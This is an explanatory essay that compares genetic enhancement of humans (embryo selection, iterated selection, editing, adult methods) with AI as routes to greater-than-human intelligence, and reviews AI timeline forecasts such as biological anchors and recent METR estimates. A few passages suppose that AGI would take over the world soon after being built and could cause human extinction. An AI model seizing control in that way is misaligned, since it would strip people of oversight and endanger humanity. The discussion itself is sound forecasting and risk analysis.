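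Much of the worry about products doesn't depend on obsolescence. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* argues that Habermas was mainly concerned with a person's awareness of having been designed, whatever the genes do. A single edit could produce that awareness, even if the technology never improved. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* objects to shaping people to fit unjust economic norms, and that objection doesn't depend on rapid progress either.

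Calling an enhancement obsolete ranks people by when they were enhanced, and that ranking needs a common measure. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher suggests that enhancement could aim at playfulness or mindfulness instead of productivity. If parents wanted different traits for their children, the children would be hard to rank.

Trade-offs would make enhancements even harder to rank, as Schaefer (2019) argues in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The change he intended may also make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus, so whether it counts as an improvement depends partly on where someone lives.

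### Fast enough to matter, slow enough to accept

Schaefer mainly objects to how fast genetic enhancements are assumed to improve. Traits such as intelligence and longevity depend on thousands of genetic interactions, so a large improvement would require editing many genes at once. Researchers would then have to wait decades to see how the children turned out. Schaefer therefore thinks large advances within five or ten years are unlikely, and expects small gains from changes to single genes.

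The delay in seeing results is a bigger obstacle for editing than for embryo selection. Researchers can test a new genetic prediction on living adults, so they can show that it is better than last year's without waiting for any embryo to grow up. But selection is limited to the embryos that parents are able to make.

Sparrow is sceptical that progress will be fast, but he assumes it will be because advocates of enhancement need that assumption. In 2015 he accepted that if significant improvements took decades, as in psychiatry, people might enjoy their advantages for 30 or 40 years and find the eventual decline tolerable.

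However, slow progress also makes enhancement much less attractive. Suppose that each year's technology raises children's intelligence test scores by one point more than the previous year's. After 30 years, newborns gain 30 points, but people born 20 years apart differ by 20 points. If the yearly improvement is only a tenth of a point, people born 20 years apart differ by two points, but a 30-point enhancement takes 300 years to develop.

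Societies have already lived with an intermediate rate of improvement. Savulescu mentions the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which was about three points a decade in many countries. People born 20 years apart differed by about six points on average, and the older ones did not become outcasts. At that pace, genetic enhancement would take a century to add 30 points.

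Progress could also be fast for a while and then stop, as the fall in DNA sequencing prices slowed after 2011. Children born during the fast period would soon be surpassed, but those born after it would have a large enhancement that stayed up to date. Sparrow accepts that his argument depends on continued progress. He thinks enhancement has limits but is unlikely to approach them for many decades.

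Sparrow also assumes that progress won't accelerate into a Singularity. If it did, he notes, goods might become so plentiful that people would compete much less for jobs and income, and being surpassed would harm them less. A forecaster who expects the Singularity within a child's lifetime therefore can't assume that the rat race Sparrow describes would last long enough to deter parents.

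## Could enhanced humans arrive before superhuman AI?

A child conceived now will turn 20 in the late 2040s. By then AI may have surpassed all humans, enhanced or not. The biological route to the Singularity therefore matters only if superhuman AI takes longer than many people expect, or if researchers find a way to enhance adults.

### What embryo selection adds

Doctors who perform in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually create several embryos and transfer one at a time to the womb. In embryo selection, a laboratory first reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The doctors then transfer the embryo with the best score. Compared with a random choice, the average gain is

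gain = i · s

Here *i* is how far the best embryo stands above the average, in standard deviations, and *s* is the spread of the predictions among siblings. For ten embryos, *i* is 1.54. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a polygenic score that explains a share *R*² of the variance in a population has a spread of 15 · √R². Siblings differ less than strangers because they have the same parents, and only about half of the genetic variance remains among them. Their spread is therefore

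s = 15 · √(R²/2)

If the score explains 10% of the variance, *s* is 3.4 and the best of ten embryos gains about 5 points. At 33%, *s* is 6.1 and the gain is about 9. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, treats 9 points as the upper limit for the best of ten, because common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation in ordinary test scores. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets *s* a little higher, at 7.5, which assumes that the score captures all the genetic variation in a trait that is half genetic.

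| Embryos | *i* | Gain at 10% of variance | Gain at 33% of variance | Gain with *s* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

Embryo selection has quickly diminishing returns. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only doubles the gain, and using a polygenic score that explains twice as much variance increases the gain by about 40%.

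Real patients gain less because the median IVF patient has about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using the best polygenic score available in 2016, Gwern calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. When he accounted for the losses recorded in two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

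Polygenic scores have since improved. By 2026 one commercial score explained 16.4% of the variance in a short British reasoning test, up from at most 10% for earlier scores. By the formula, choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain 6.6 points. But parents who pass on helpful variants may also provide a helpful home, and a score that picks up the home's effect will overstate what choosing an embryo can do. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies that sell these predictions, therefore stresses the need to test them on siblings. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the commercial score's effect was 12% smaller, which lowers the gain to 5.8 points. The reasoning test also takes only a few minutes and measures ability imprecisely, and correcting for this raises the gain to about 7 points.

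Outsiders can't fully check the score because the company has not published its exact method. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry. Among African American children, its effect was about a third smaller, which would reduce a gain of 7 points to fewer than 5.

In 2025, American companies charged about $6,000 to $50,000, on top of the cost of IVF, for reports that included predictions of IQ. Customers can easily misread these reports because some companies describe the difference between the best and worst embryos, which is about twice the gain over a random choice. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical review, concludes that selecting for a continuous trait such as intelligence has limited use. It finds more promise in disease prevention, where choosing the embryo at lowest risk could cut the relative risk of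 some diseases by nearly half.

A gain of 7 IQ points would make little difference to the Singularity. If every child gained that much, about four times as many people would score above 145. If only 3% of births involved selection, the number would rise by about 10%. These additional high scorers would be welcome in science, but they would be far from having greater-than-human intelligence.

### Stronger methods

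Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected much larger changes if scientists could grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Doctors can't safely extract many more eggs from a woman than they do now, but a laboratory could grow hundreds from a sample of her skin. With the 2026 score, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 points and the best of 1,000 about 15.

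Biologists have bred healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but human cells are harder to work with. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and fertilised them. Most of the resulting embryos stopped developing, and the rest had abnormal chromosomes. That method also uses a donated egg for each embryo, so it would help infertile couples more than couples who want hundreds of embryos. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), the most detailed recent case for the biological route, still lists efficient production of eggs and sperm as one of the main technical barriers.

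The same barrier holds up iterated embryo selection, which repeats selection in cell culture. Shulman first described the method in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would

- create embryos and choose those with the best scores;
- take stem cells from them and turn these into new eggs and sperm;
- combine the eggs and sperm into new embryos, and repeat.

Sparrow calls iterated embryo selection "in vitro eugenics". The abstract quoted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* describes scientists producing several human generations in the laboratory. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten ordinary generations. The total gain could be several standard deviations, although each round would add less as selection used up the available variation. Gwern guesses that the first such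 embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million. At that price a laboratory couldn't make them separately for each couple, so the children might not be related to the parents who raised them.

Embryo editing isn't limited by the number of eggs, but a large gain would need many edits. If each edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits, each with some risk of damaging the genome elsewhere. Editors also need to know which variants cause a difference. A polygenic score doesn't require this knowledge, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and one with no effect can serve as a marker for one that has an effect. Editing the marker would do nothing. Many countries prohibit editing embryos for reproduction, and in 2025 several professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium on it.

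Cloning would avoid the need for prediction. Gwern estimates that cloning an exceptional person could produce a gain of three to four standard deviations. But Benson-Tilsen says that breeders who clone pets may implant hundreds of embryos, and that most fail and many of the rest are born with serious defects. He considers this a good reason to forbid human cloning.

These methods have been slow to arrive. Based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, Gwern estimated that selection among hundreds of embryos was more than five years away and iterated selection more than ten. Nearly ten years later, clinics still offer neither. He also warned that iterated selection might not be feasible for decades, and that stem-cell research has no steady cost curve to extrapolate.

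The largest projected gains also go well beyond the evidence. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to be able to choose an average expected IQ of about 175, five standard deviations above the mean. The relationship between polygenic scores and IQ is roughly linear up to about two standard deviations above the mean. He thinks 175 is probably feasible and safe after a lot more work, but he is still investigating how genes affect IQ at the top of the range. One reader objects that the effects of thousands of genetic variants may not simply add up when a laboratory combines them.

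### The years before an enhanced child can help

Every method that changes an embryo has the same maturation lag. The time until it can affect research is

time to develop the method + pregnancy + 20 years or more

If a method reached clinics in 2036, the first people born using it would turn 20 in about 2057. Most scientists need several more years of study before they contribute much, so the main work of this group may start closer to 2065.

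If the hazard rate for superhuman AI is 5% a year, the probability that it arrives within 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 10% a year, the probability is 88%. The table shows the chance that superhuman AI has not arrived by the time enhanced people might be ready. The displacement model used earlier gives slightly different figures because it applies the hazard continuously rather than once a year.

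| Years from now | No superhuman AI yet, at 5% a year | No superhuman AI yet, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% |
| 40 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% |

The 20-year row describes children conceived almost immediately, who could benefit only from ordinary embryo selection. The lower rows are more relevant to the stronger methods.

Bostrom doubted that enhanced people would be the final stage of intelligence, even if they came first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared AI with brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, reports that he thought biological enhancement was likely to succeed through steady progress and might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He thought the path to AI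 was less clear and might involve sudden jumps. He also thought most of the routes would probably lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom explained that machines can ultimately process far more information than any brain, even an enhanced one. He also thought that enhanced people would bring superhuman machines closer because they would be better at computer science. Yet he called enhancing humanity first "perhaps the most attractive path", since more competent people would oversee the arrival of superhuman AI. He therefore ranked machines higher on potential and human enhancement higher on safety, but neither ranking is evidence that enhanced people will be ready in time.

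He cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. A child conceived in 2014 would be about 35 by then, while one conceived in 2036 would be 13. The delay in developing stronger biological methods has therefore made enhanced humans less likely to arrive first. Many forecasters now also expect AI much sooner than the survey's respondents did.

### Does help in 40 years still count?

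Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years, but he argues that nobody should be very confident that it will arrive that soon. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can reason about unfamiliar problems and improve itself, and that would probably take over the world soon after people built it. He thinks today's AI systems are skilled mainly at tasks with plenty of human examples to imitate. They still learn much less efficiently than people and are worse at forming new concepts, so he doesn't take their rapid progress as evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas needed to build AGI.

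This reply has become harder to defend, because AI has settled mathematical problems whose answers were not in anyone's data. When a reader raised AI's success with new theorems and software attacks, Benson-Tilsen said he had never doubted current methods could achieve these things. His answer is consistent, but his case now depends on abilities that are harder to test. Uncertainty about what remains to be discovered is still a good reason to avoid a probability near 100%.

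In the displacement model, a slow project can be worth funding even if its rival will probably arrive first. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI development is fast, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year if it hasn't already, and a 30% chance that it is slow, with a 2% chance each year. The chance that AGI has not arrived after 40 years is then about 14%. More than nine tenths of that comes from the slow scenario, so research on reprogenetics is useful mainly if AGI development turns out to be slow.

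Benson-Tilsen also asks how much it would help to make enhanced people available sooner. If they would end the danger from AGI, having them ready in year 40 rather than year 50 removes the risk from the ten years in between. The reduction is

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

where *h* is the yearly hazard. This comes to about 5 percentage points at a hazard of 5% and about 1 point at 10%. He considers even a single point very valuable, because the harm in question is human extinction.

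A pause in AI development would make reprogenetics more useful. If governments stopped progress towards AGI for 20 of the next 40 years, only 20 dangerous years would pass before year 40. In that case, getting enhanced people ten years earlier would cut the risk by about 14 percentage points at a hazard of 5%, or 8 at 10%. Benson-Tilsen argues that people who campaign for a pause also need a plan for using the time. He writes that if there is only one long-term solution, having it a year earlier is as valuable as extending the pause by a year.

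He suggests, more tentatively, that a credible biological plan might weaken the motive to build AGI, since people could hope for new medicines and inventions from smarter humans instead. He doesn't expect a large effect, because many developers also want money, power or status.

### Would enhanced people end the danger?

The 5-point and 1-point figures hold only if AGI would be catastrophic when it came before enhanced people were ready, and if these people would otherwise remove the danger completely. If AGI had only a 50% chance of being catastrophic and enhanced people had a 25% chance of solving the problem, the 5-point benefit would shrink to about 0.6 points and the 1-point benefit to about 0.1. To get either benefit, funders would also have to bring the technology forward by ten years, which may be impossible if the biology proves difficult.

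Benson-Tilsen argues that smarter people would help make AGI safe because the problem is mainly conceptual and needs insight more than money. If it proved too hard even for enhanced people, they might find better ways to enforce a ban, improve how society makes decisions, or develop stronger enhancement. He hopes some of them would also happen to be wise, since wisdom is harder to measure or select for than intelligence.

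But intelligence doesn't determine what people work on. One reader argues that recruiting clever people to think about AGI has already been tried, and that it sped up AI. Another points out that if more people build AGI than try to make it safe, raising everyone's intelligence may help the builders more. Bostrom also holds that enhanced people would bring superhuman machines closer.

Enhanced people could therefore either reduce or increase the danger. Suppose the hazard is 5% a year and enhanced people halve it from year 40 to year 50, rather than ending the danger. The total risk by year 50 falls by 2.3 percentage points. If they instead raise the hazard by half over the same years, the total risk rises by 1.8 points. Benson-Tilsen says his FAQ leaves out the reasons why enhancement might increase the danger, though he discusses them elsewhere. His calculation estimates the benefit of enhanced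 people on the assumption that they would solve the problem.

Other readers worry that very intelligent people might themselves become dangerous. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhanced children would grow up in different families and countries, with different beliefs, and would stay close to the existing human range. This makes them unlikely to form a united group, but also unlikely to all choose to work on making AI safe.

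### Could adults be enhanced sooner?

Improving an adult's brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Adults, unlike embryos, can also consent to an experiment. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave reprogenetics to work on enhancing adults if that project had resources like those of the Manhattan Project. Without them, he doubts that enhancing adults would be faster than reprogenetics.

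Drugs and better nutrition are the simplest options. *SRG 4* reports that nutrition can bring modest gains, and one participant in the reading group estimated that preventing iodine deficiency adds 3 or 4 IQ points on average. That is well worth having where people lack iodine, but it mostly repairs a deficit. Bostrom thought drugs said to improve thinking were probably not very promising.

Gene editing would have to reach a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. The skull and the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances out of the brain, make delivery difficult, and the immune system may attack whatever gets through. Many of the relevant genes also have much of their effect before birth, so changing them in an adult may come too late. Adult brains have lost many of the connections and much of the flexibility that children have, so the same genetic change may do less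 in an adult, or may cause problems that a developing brain could have adjusted to.

Brain-computer interfaces already help some patients communicate or control robotic arms, but Bostrom thought they were unlikely to produce superintelligence. The interfaces require risky surgery, and eyes and ears already carry information into the brain very well. More input would help little if the brain couldn't think about it any faster. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Benson-Tilsen is less dismissive, but he expects that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take years of research and that several such increases might be necessary.

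Brain emulation would copy a brain's structure into software. Researchers would preserve a brain, slice it thinly, map its connections from microscope images, and run the resulting model on a computer. A successful copy could run faster than a living person and would not need years to grow up. At recent costs per neuron, however, mapping one human brain would cost over $8 trillion. Bostrom also expected the research to help people build brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of a person. If he is right, work on emulation could bring superhuman AI sooner.

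These methods also take a long time to test. Researchers can check genetic predictions against data from millions of living people, but they have no comparable data on adult enhancement. They might have to wait a year after treatment to see whether a single volunteer's thinking had improved. Even that result could mislead, because practice raises scores on intelligence tests. Animal experiments can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it improves human reasoning.

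For illustration, if a method for enhancing adults took eight rounds of experiments, each lasting two and a half years, it would take 20 years to develop, as long as an enhanced child takes to mature. But if the third round succeeded, adults could benefit within a decade, which is too soon for a newborn to grow up and do research. Adult methods are therefore a better choice for someone who expects AGI early and is willing to accept a low chance of success, while reprogenetics has a clearer scientific path but a delay that nobody can shorten much.

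### Is slowness an advantage?

Some people want the biological route because it is slow. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, an essay replying to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that humanity should spend at least the next century improving people instead of building superhuman AI. Slower change gives people more time to think about each step. Parliaments could debate one generation of enhancement before the next, and laws would have time to work.

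If an AI developer trains a new model every six months and a human generation takes 25 years, people have 50 times as long to consider each generation of enhanced children as each generation of AI. Human enhancement would also bring less change within a lifetime than AI would, so fewer people would find their skills worthless in middle age.

The essay lists other advantages of enhanced humans over AI. They would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, so they would have less reason to make the world unliveable for others. They would be expensive to raise, whereas a company can copy an AI system cheaply, so people of ordinary ability could keep their jobs for longer. Thousands of families would bring them up, and no single laboratory would control them. Biology also limits enhancement, because brains can't grow much larger and the existing gene pool contains only so many useful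 variants.

Millidge, by contrast, thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align with human values than AI, because controlling what they want would require huge advances in neuroscience. The only advantage he sees in the biological route is that it will come late, probably in the last decades of this century. The essay replies that most people already consider it wrong to kill or steal, and that moderately enhanced people who grew up in similar societies would probably agree. That expectation is reasonable for small enhancements but less certain for larger ones.

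The slowness of human enhancement gives people more time to think only if they also restrain AI. If AI continues at its present pace, it will have changed the world long before an enhancement process that takes a century is finished. The argument is therefore a reason to prefer a future in which enhancement comes first, but it doesn't show that such a future is likely.

Time to think is also less useful without evidence. Suppose 100,000 enhanced children were born each year and one of the changes caused an illness that appeared at age 20. Two million people would carry the change before doctors saw the first cases. Iterated embryo selection makes this worse, because a laboratory could complete ten generations before any child was born. To get the safety that slow enhancement seems to offer, societies would have to wait for each group of children to grow up before going further, which would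 take at least 20 years per step.

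## How does the comparison change forecasts of the Singularity?

Forecasters have used the comparison with biology to extend a curve of accelerating change, to measure machines against the brain, and to rank the routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Each use can produce a date for the Singularity, but in practice that date depends much more on how fast computing grows than on biology.

### Kurzweil's two dates

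Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He presents both as the next steps on the long curve from the first cells to the computer, but he calculates them using only an estimate of the brain's computing power and a forecast of what computing will cost.

According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he reduced the estimate to 10¹⁶ and moved the hardware date to around 2020. He then allowed most of a decade for scientists to work out the brain's methods through increasingly detailed scans, and so forecast 2029 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation.

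For 2045 he multiplied 10¹⁶ operations per second by ten billion people, which gives 10²⁶ for all human brains together. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would provide

(10¹² / 10³) · 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ operations per second,

or a billion times the power of all human brains. Kurzweil judged that this would be disruptive enough to count as the Singularity. He expected new machines to match all human brains in the early 2030s, so a lower threshold would have given a date more than a decade earlier.

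Another problem is the length of the gap between 2029 and 2045. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil about this gap at a talk in about 2004. If AIs thought thousands of times faster than people, they could put thousands of years of thought into better chips, so computing should improve much faster than before. Kurzweil replied that faster research by AI is what will keep Moore's law on track. His curve allows for some acceleration, but he fitted it to a century in which people did all the research. If Yudkowsky is right, the second date should follow the first much sooner.

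### From Moravec's brain to Cotra's anchors

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of his later estimate. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both forecasts came true early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer this fast out of Apple desktop machines for about $5 million, and by 2020 a $500 games console was fast enough.

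Moravec's own date for intelligent machines is less clear. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec predicted them for about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and thought the book implied a date between 2010 and 2030. Another reader cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

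Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a brain. Developers of modern AI also have to train a system, which takes far more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much training would produce "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI explains that she treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough, and considered six ways to count it. These are her biological anchors:

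- the computing one human brain does while growing up;
- the computing all nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved;
- the training needed by a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes;
- the training needed by a network comparable to the brain, in three versions that differ in whether each lesson takes seconds, weeks or years.

The evolution anchor is the largest. A rough version of the sum takes 10²¹ animals alive at any time, 10⁴ operations per second for each, and a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds:

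10²¹ · 10⁴ · 3 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

Nearly all of these animals are nematodes (tiny worms), so the calculation can ignore the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a total of 10⁴⁵, while Yudkowsky remembers a version from about 2006 that came to roughly 10⁴³.

To turn an anchor into a date, Cotra compared it with "effective" computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If effective computing multiplies by *g* each year, then

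years to wait = ln(computing needed / computing available) / ln(g)

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose that transformative AI would take 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of 2020. If effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it would do so in under 12 years, in 2032. By comparison, a ten-thousandfold error in the estimate of computing needed would move the date by only seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

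Cotra's model implied these growth rates for the early 2020s, and later data supported them. She divided her probability among the anchors and assumed that growth would slow in later decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She cut this to about 30% because researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative system that nobody has built. The actual figure for leading models was about 200%. Astral Codex Ten notes that she had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

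Such corrections moved Cotra's forecast a long way. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, moving the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Cotra had already shortened her own median to 2040 in 2022. None of these changes came from better counts of neurons or worms. Astral Codex Ten found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, would hardly have changed the original forecast.

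### Does biology determine how much computing AI needs?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Biology provides one figure for the computing a mind requires, and that figure describes evolution, which worked without any knowledge of how to build minds.

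The brain may also be a poor guide because it computes so differently from a chip. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can imitate parallel work by doing the steps in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't generally imitate a long sequence. Yudkowsky therefore thinks skilled designers could match the brain with fewer operations.

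Yudkowsky compares the anchors with a forecast based on electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they would see the same mistake in the anchors if they knew as much about how brains and chips use computation.

A weakness of the comparison with electricity is that using more watts for the same computing doesn't improve AI systems, whereas they have improved steadily as developers used more computing to train them. Computing is therefore a better measure of progress than power, though this doesn't prove that brains and machines need similar amounts of computing.

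Defenders also say that the anchors are more useful as limits than as best guesses. If researchers could afford as many operations as evolution used, they would probably find a way to build an intelligent machine, perhaps with far fewer operations. Cold Takes, a blog that summarises Cotra's report, argues that even the most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century if AI keeps growing at the rates in her report. This is a reason to doubt very late dates, but the limit is loose because the evolution anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains and leaves out the environment they needed to evolve.

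In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing. He pointed out that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human effort by only a few, and that hardware seemed to explain more of the progress. Chess partly supports him, but it also shows that how much of the progress comes from computing depends on the level one is trying to reach. Christiano estimated that someone could have won the 1995 computer championship with a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing by using modern chess software, or with less than a thousandth by using modern hardware and the old software. But the old software could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any hardware, so software mattered more for that goal.

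Since 2021, Cotra's method has held up better than her date. Yudkowsky suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, but they kept improving. Astral Codex Ten finds no sign so far of the new approach to AI that he expected to make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. But he was right to expect an earlier date than hers. Her biggest mistake was about the growth of knowledge about algorithms, one of the two factors that Yudkowsky said Moravec couldn't plot.

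### Adding a slow route to a fast one

A forecaster who ranks the routes can ask how much the biological one changes the expected date. Suppose AI surpasses people with a hazard rate *h*, and that enhanced people can't do so for the first *L* years but have a hazard rate *b* after that. The average wait for whichever comes first is

1/h − e^(−hL) · [1/h − 1/(h + b)]

The first term is the wait for AI alone. The rest is the time saved by having a second route, and it shrinks quickly as *hL* grows, because AI will usually have arrived before the second route opens. The table uses a biological lag of 30 years and a hazard of 5% a year afterwards. These figures are generous because embryo selection as clinics now offer it would not produce anyone with greater-than-human intelligence.

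| Hazard rate for AI | Average wait, AI only | Average wait, both routes | Chance that biology is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10 years | 9.8 years | 2% |
| 1% a year | 100 years | 38 years | 62% |
| 0 for 30 years, then 10% a year | 40 years | 37 years | 33% |

The biological route brings the average date forward by two months if AI's hazard is 10%, but by more than 60 years if AI has stalled and its hazard is only 1%. The last row represents an international halt to AI. A 30-year halt gives biology a one-in-three chance of coming first, but a 15-year halt gives it only about 7%, because AI would have a 15-year head start once the halt ended.

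Most forecasters report a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. This hides the effect of a slow route. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the 10% hazard and a 10% chance to the 1% hazard. The median wait is about eight years with or without biology, but the average falls from 19 years to under 13 because biology shortens the very long waits. Anyone deciding whether to fund the biological route should therefore look at the whole range of possible dates.

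### How the dated predictions have fared

The table scores predictions against the situation in December 2026. It uses the strict meaning of the Singularity, which requires greater-than-human intelligence, not just very rapid change.

| Prediction | Made in | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good: explosive progress by machines in 1978 | 1962 | Wrong |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | 1965 | Wrong |
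| Moravec: 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 by 2030 | 1988 | Right, about ten years early |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open |
| Yudkowsky: self-improving AI transcends humanity in 2020 | 1999 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | 2001 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Open |
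| Cotra: even odds of transformative AI by 2052 | 2020 | Open, but probably too late |

Yudkowsky made his prediction as a teenager and now discusses it as a mistake. Kurzweil's hardware forecast was far too high. In 2023 a leading graphics card cost about $1,600 and did around 8 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/400 of the computing power he expected. Less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for much of AI, narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

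Vinge's window has four years left. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Some people at the 1992 workshop thought that single neurons might compute far more than most scientists believed. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate the design of better machines. Processors did stop getting much faster at single tasks in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip. Total performance kept rising, which counts in Vinge's favour.

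If greater-than-human intelligence arrives by 2030, Vinge will deserve credit for a forecast made 37 years in advance. But his success would be little evidence for the comparison with evolution, since he based his range of dates on hardware trends. The predictions that are still open also look good partly because their dates are late, and nobody can yet show that a forecast for 2045 is wrong.

Early forecasters mostly expected AI too soon, but recent ones have underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Forecasters with excellent records on world events were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18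 months would have forecast well.

### What forecasters expect now

The most influential recent evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

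The estimate is less certain than this interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4. The index also covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers.

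Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They name the METR report as the biggest single reason for the change.

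They take METR's figures to mean that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. Under their own model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even with the settings of its most bullish author. They then extended several trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July to September 2027 |
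| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
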